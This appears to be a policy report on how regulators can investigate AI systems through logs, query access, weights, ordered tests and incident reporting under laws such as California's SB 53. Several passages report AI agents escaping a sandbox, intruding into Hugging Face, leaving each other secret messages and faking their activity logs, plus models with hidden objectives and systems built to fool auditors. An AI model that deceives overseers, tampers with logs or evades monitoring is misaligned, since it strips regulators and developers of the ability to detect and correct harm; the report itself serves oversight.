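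An AI agent may also tamper with its own logs. The evaluation group METR found that the agents in OpenAI's July incident had faked parts of their activity records, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Companies therefore need to store logs where agents cannot change them. An outside record, like the one Hugging Face kept, provides a further check.

The main risk is to privacy, and researchers have tried ways to reduce it. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe a 2023 trial with the French video platform Dailymotion. The company loaded a secure server with data about its videos and how strongly its algorithm recommended each one. Outside researchers wrote their analysis code using mock data. Dailymotion reviewed the code and let it run on the real data, and the researchers received the results without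 seeing that data. They found that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

A state could count harmful ChatGPT replies in a similar way. Its software would search a sample of conversations on OpenAI's server, and its staff would read only a few of them. OpenAI would supply the data, so the sample could still be incomplete. Dailymotion could also have refused any question. Beers and Toner suggest that legislation could require companies to cooperate, and in an investigation a court order could do the same.

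### Explaining a system from its recorded decisions

*Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, August 2026) describes a statistical method that could help investigators who have stored decisions but no model access. The method fits a simple model to a system's recorded inputs and outputs while repeatedly hiding some of the inputs at random. It scores each input by how much knowing it should change a prediction of the system's output. The method requires no new queries, and it can include facts that the system never received, such as an estimate of each applicant's sex.

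Auditors without model access often train an imitation of the system and study that instead. The news organization The Markup did this with Amazon's product rankings. When Rawal and colleagues repeated the audit, they built five imitations that were all between 69% and 72% accurate but differed in which factors mattered. Amazon could therefore have disputed any finding by choosing another imitation. A new method, applied directly to the recorded rankings, showed that the most important factor was whether the product was an Amazon brand. It also showed that products sold by Amazon itself had an advantage, which the imitations had not revealed.

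The researchers then tested systems built to mislead auditors. These systems discriminated by race or sex in real cases but not on the artificial inputs that two common explanation tools create. In nine of ten experiments, those tools identified the true factor as the most important no more than 5% of the time. The new method identified it more than 89% of the time in every experiment, and every time in six of the ten.

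However, a factor can predict a decision without causing it. In the worked lending example, the lender decided by credit band alone and approved 52.5% of all applicants. Knowing an applicant's group changes the predicted chance of approval from 52.5% to 60% or 45%, so the method would still give the group some importance.

### Query access, including to withdrawn versions

Query access settles that kind of doubt by letting investigators run counterfactual tests. It would help most with systems the public cannot use. New York could have submitted the same Apple Card application twice, changing only whether the applicant's name was on the mortgage. Massachusetts could have run the same applicant through Earnest's model with a different college's default rate.

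When the company has replaced the system, investigators also need the old version. A right to query it would require a duty to keep it, along with dated copies of the standing instructions, filters and settings used with the weights. Storage is cheap, since a trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte. Running the model costs more, and the company would have to guard copies with known flaws. Investigators could send their queries to the company's own servers, so the company would not have to hand over the weights.

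Dehghantanha and Homayoun explain that, without such a duty, an investigator who sees only inputs and outputs can preserve the transcripts, times and version label. If the provider then updates the model without notice, nobody can reproduce the result. Even with a preserved copy, investigators could not repeat a user's conversations with GPT-4o exactly.

### The power to order a test

Neither the FTC nor a state attorney general can usually make a company measure something before a lawsuit. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, has more power over the online services covered by the Online Safety Act. It can require a company to "obtain or generate" information, so the company cannot just reply that it does not know. It can also require remote access to watch a service's algorithms operate, or to see the results of a test Ofcom has ordered.

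The Act covers search services and services where users share content, so Ofcom could not use it to examine a lender's model or a hospital's software. Ofcom has enforced its ordinary demands for information, and in October 2025 it fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring them. That fine does not show how well tests work when Ofcom orders them.

Investigators would benefit from a power like Ofcom's to order a company to run new tests. With it, the FTC could have told Rite Aid to rerun a month of faces against a shorter watchlist. American investigators come closest to this power in car safety, where NHTSA asked Tesla to assess a newer camera technique.

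When investigators order a test, the company runs it and can choose favorable conditions. The order should therefore specify the version, the inputs, the number of runs and what counts as an error, and require the company to hand over every result. Investigators need some technical knowledge to write such an order, though much less than they would need to run the model.

### Internal access

Researchers have argued for years about how much access to a system's internals an auditor needs. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites 2024 work in which some researchers considered query access a necessary minimum and others thought it insufficient for a rigorous audit. In a 2025 exercise, a team with access to a model's weights and training data found an objective that the developers had hidden in the model, while a team with only query access did not.

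Internal access can reveal why a system gives a particular answer, and it may uncover behavior that no tester thought to look for. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that investigators with full access can compare the weights of two versions of a model, trace outputs to training data and look for a planted trigger. Their proposed scheme covers four stages of an investigation (collection, preservation, analysis and reporting) and three levels of access, but they have not tested it on real incidents.

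The European Commission has broad powers of this kind over general-purpose AI models, the sort behind chatbots. Under the AI Act, it can require documents from a developer. If these are not enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model by querying it or through deeper access, including to the source code. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could begin enforcing these rules on August 2, 2026, so the powers have little track record.

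For high-risk systems such as hiring tools, enforcement falls mainly to national regulators. Rawal and colleagues note that these regulators can see test data and outputs but cannot always try new inputs. They can demand the source code only if it is necessary and their other checks have proved insufficient.

The largest risks of added access are to secrecy and security. A thief who copied the weights would have the model itself, including any dangerous abilities. Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders can extract training data or copy a model's behavior even with ordinary queries.

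The UK's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic tried a way to protect both sides' secrets, which Beers and Toner also describe. They put a model and a set of biology questions in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that certifies which code it has run. This kept the weights from the institute and the questions from Anthropic, and the evaluation took less than two hours. But the model was GPT-2, from 2019, and both it and the questions were already public, so the trial tested the procedure without any real secrets at risk. A current model would need far more engineering.

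Staffing may be the harder limit for states. California's attorney general plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Hirst and Hossain's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. States may also be able to use outside specialists. California has passed SB 813, on independent organizations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. Texas can recover investigative expenses when it sues under HB 149.

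### How much each kind of access adds

Goyal and colleagues measured how much an audit gains from more access, data and computing power. They trained detectors, which are small neural networks, on three tasks and varied the information each one received. At the lowest level of access, a detector received only the system's outputs. Higher levels added the system's scores or probabilities, and then its hidden layers, the numbers it computes between input and output.

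For the first two tasks, the researchers trained more than 3,000 small classifiers to audit. For the third, they used four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights each. Detection scores range from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect).

| Task | Gain from more access | Gain from more data |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between two groups' average results | Error fell by 1 to 3 percentage points | Error fell by 4 to 10 points with a large enough detector |
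| Detect that a company has substituted a false output | Average score rose from 0.50 to about 0.69 | None without access, and little beyond about 100 queries per model with it |
| Detect a language model's lie | Score rose from 0.90 to 0.98 with one hidden layer and 3,000 transcripts | Score rose by about 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with one or more |

Computing power mattered mainly for the first task, where a larger detector cut the error by 2 to 10 points.

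As in the lending cases, the outputs already contain the information needed to estimate the gap, so an investigator should ask for more decisions before asking for weights. Detecting substitution matters when a company answers an investigator's queries on its own servers, because the company could return the result for a different applicant. No number of outputs alone could reveal the switch.

More access sometimes made the results worse. Detectors that scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on averaged 0.67 on other kinds. For one of those kinds, the score fell when the detector used hidden layers, probably because it had learned details specific to its training examples. More data also tended to lower scores on unfamiliar lies. An investigator with internal access could therefore be confidently wrong about a new kind of failure.

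The study can guide real investigations, but it did not test any. Its classifiers had only five inputs, while some auto lenders' models had more than 1,000. Its lie detectors were trained mainly on examples from models instructed to lie. Other audit methods might also do better with the same access.

### Where logs would beat weights

Dehghantanha and Homayoun's hypothetical case shows why access to a model's weights may not be enough to explain a harm. They list five possible reasons why a financial assistant promoted a fraudulent product: poisoned training data, a model update, a corrupted entry in the documents it consulted, a malicious instruction hidden in its input, and weak controls on transactions. Only the first two would change the model's weights, so an investigator with only the weights could find nothing wrong with them and still not know what happened. Logs of the documents,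 inputs and transactions could reveal the other three.

Some real cases follow the same pattern. An investigator could not learn from nH Predict's weights whether reviewers followed its predictions, or from the code in Cruise's taxi who knew about the dragging. The investigator could find both answers in the companies' records.

The outside review of the Hugging Face intrusion lacked both kinds of evidence. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. They could examine only the period from June 26 to July 13, although Mission Local reports that OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards or response had worked.

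Query access would have let the researchers test whether the model tended to break out of a restricted environment, but it could not have shown who saw the warning signs in May. Logs of the alerts, with records of who opened them, might have shown this, and a state can demand them without any new access right.

Access to the weights is most useful when the suspected fault is in the model itself, as with the hidden objective in the 2025 exercise. It also helps when the logs no longer exist.

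### What vendors must tell deployers

Requiring vendors to inform deployers would help investigators who start with a hospital or a shop. Rite Aid and its vendors never exchanged test results, and many of the 30 hospitals that California wrote to probably had little to send. If vendors had to give deployers accuracy results, known weaknesses and notice of updates, investigators would get these from their first demand to the deployer.

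HB 149 includes a narrow version of this duty. It amends Texas privacy law so that a company processing personal data for a customer must help the customer meet security requirements for data that an AI system collects or stores. The company must also give the customer the information it needs for data protection assessments. A hospital could use these rules to ask how a vendor protects patients' records, but not how often the vendor's summaries are wrong.

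The EU's rules for high-risk systems go further, requiring instructions for use to state the level of accuracy the provider has tested and any known circumstances that could affect it. The EU has delayed these rules, among others.

A right to the vendor's error rates would expose less confidential information than the other access rights, because an error rate reveals little about how a product works. But the vendor's figure may not hold at the deployer's site, as hospitals found with Epic's sepsis model. If the vendor had never tested the product, it would have no error rate to disclose unless the law also required testing.

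### Incident reports and the Hugging Face intrusion

Investigators cannot demand records of an incident they do not know about. California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, but not to the public. The deadline is 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

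The intrusion into Hugging Face did not qualify. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, or changes or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
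- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior.

Nobody died or was injured in the intrusion, and the damage fell far short of the law's definition of a catastrophe, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Mission Local reported that an official from the emergency office said at a legislative hearing on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold". The law also excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

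That exclusion may be unclear in practice. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception of its own staff, yet the agents left each other secret messages and faked logs. A prosecutor could argue that this deception fell outside the test's purpose. The state would still have to show that the deception revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the company is the first to judge whether it did.

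California had not changed the definition by mid-November. In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules in September, and his office published recommendations on November 18. The recommendations include broader incident reporting, independent testing at every stage of development, and a power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). Most of this would require legislation, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly in January (Newsroom America, 2026, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*).

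NHTSA's crash order offers a better model for defining a reportable incident. It uses triggers such as airbag deployment, which leave a carmaker little room to decide that a crash was unimportant. A similar rule for AI developers could require a report whenever an agent enters a computer system without the system owner's permission. OpenAI would then have had to file a dated report on many of the incidents that California could not get it to describe. The rule should also require developers to report the number of test runs, so that the state could calculate an incident rate.

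Reports would still cover only what the company noticed and disclosed. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compared SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act, which sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and requires developers to register. They found that neither law provides for independent verification and that regulators cannot tell which systems a company is using internally. They also examined a federal bill that would let regulators request code, data and weights. Regulators would first have to know which companies to investigate, and purely internal systems give them no signal.

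### Federal override

Congress could remove some of the states' powers. When Texas's governor signed HB 149 in June 2025, Congress was considering a bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. In his signing letter, printed with the Texas Legislature's *Texas HB 149 Responsible Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), he told state agencies to protect their federal funding if such a ban became law. The Senate removed the ban the following month. In December 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. As of September 2026, the United States had no comprehensive federal AI law.

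A ban limited to laws about AI would threaten SB 53's incident reports and HB 149's list of demands. It would affect the investigations of OpenAI less, because the states have relied mainly on general laws against deceptive or unfair business practices, which also give them their subpoena power.

A federal reporting rule could limit California's direct access to reports without overriding state law. SB 53 lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal rule in place of its own, even if the federal rule does not require reports to California. If the state accepted such a rule, its investigators might have to ask the federal government for the reports.
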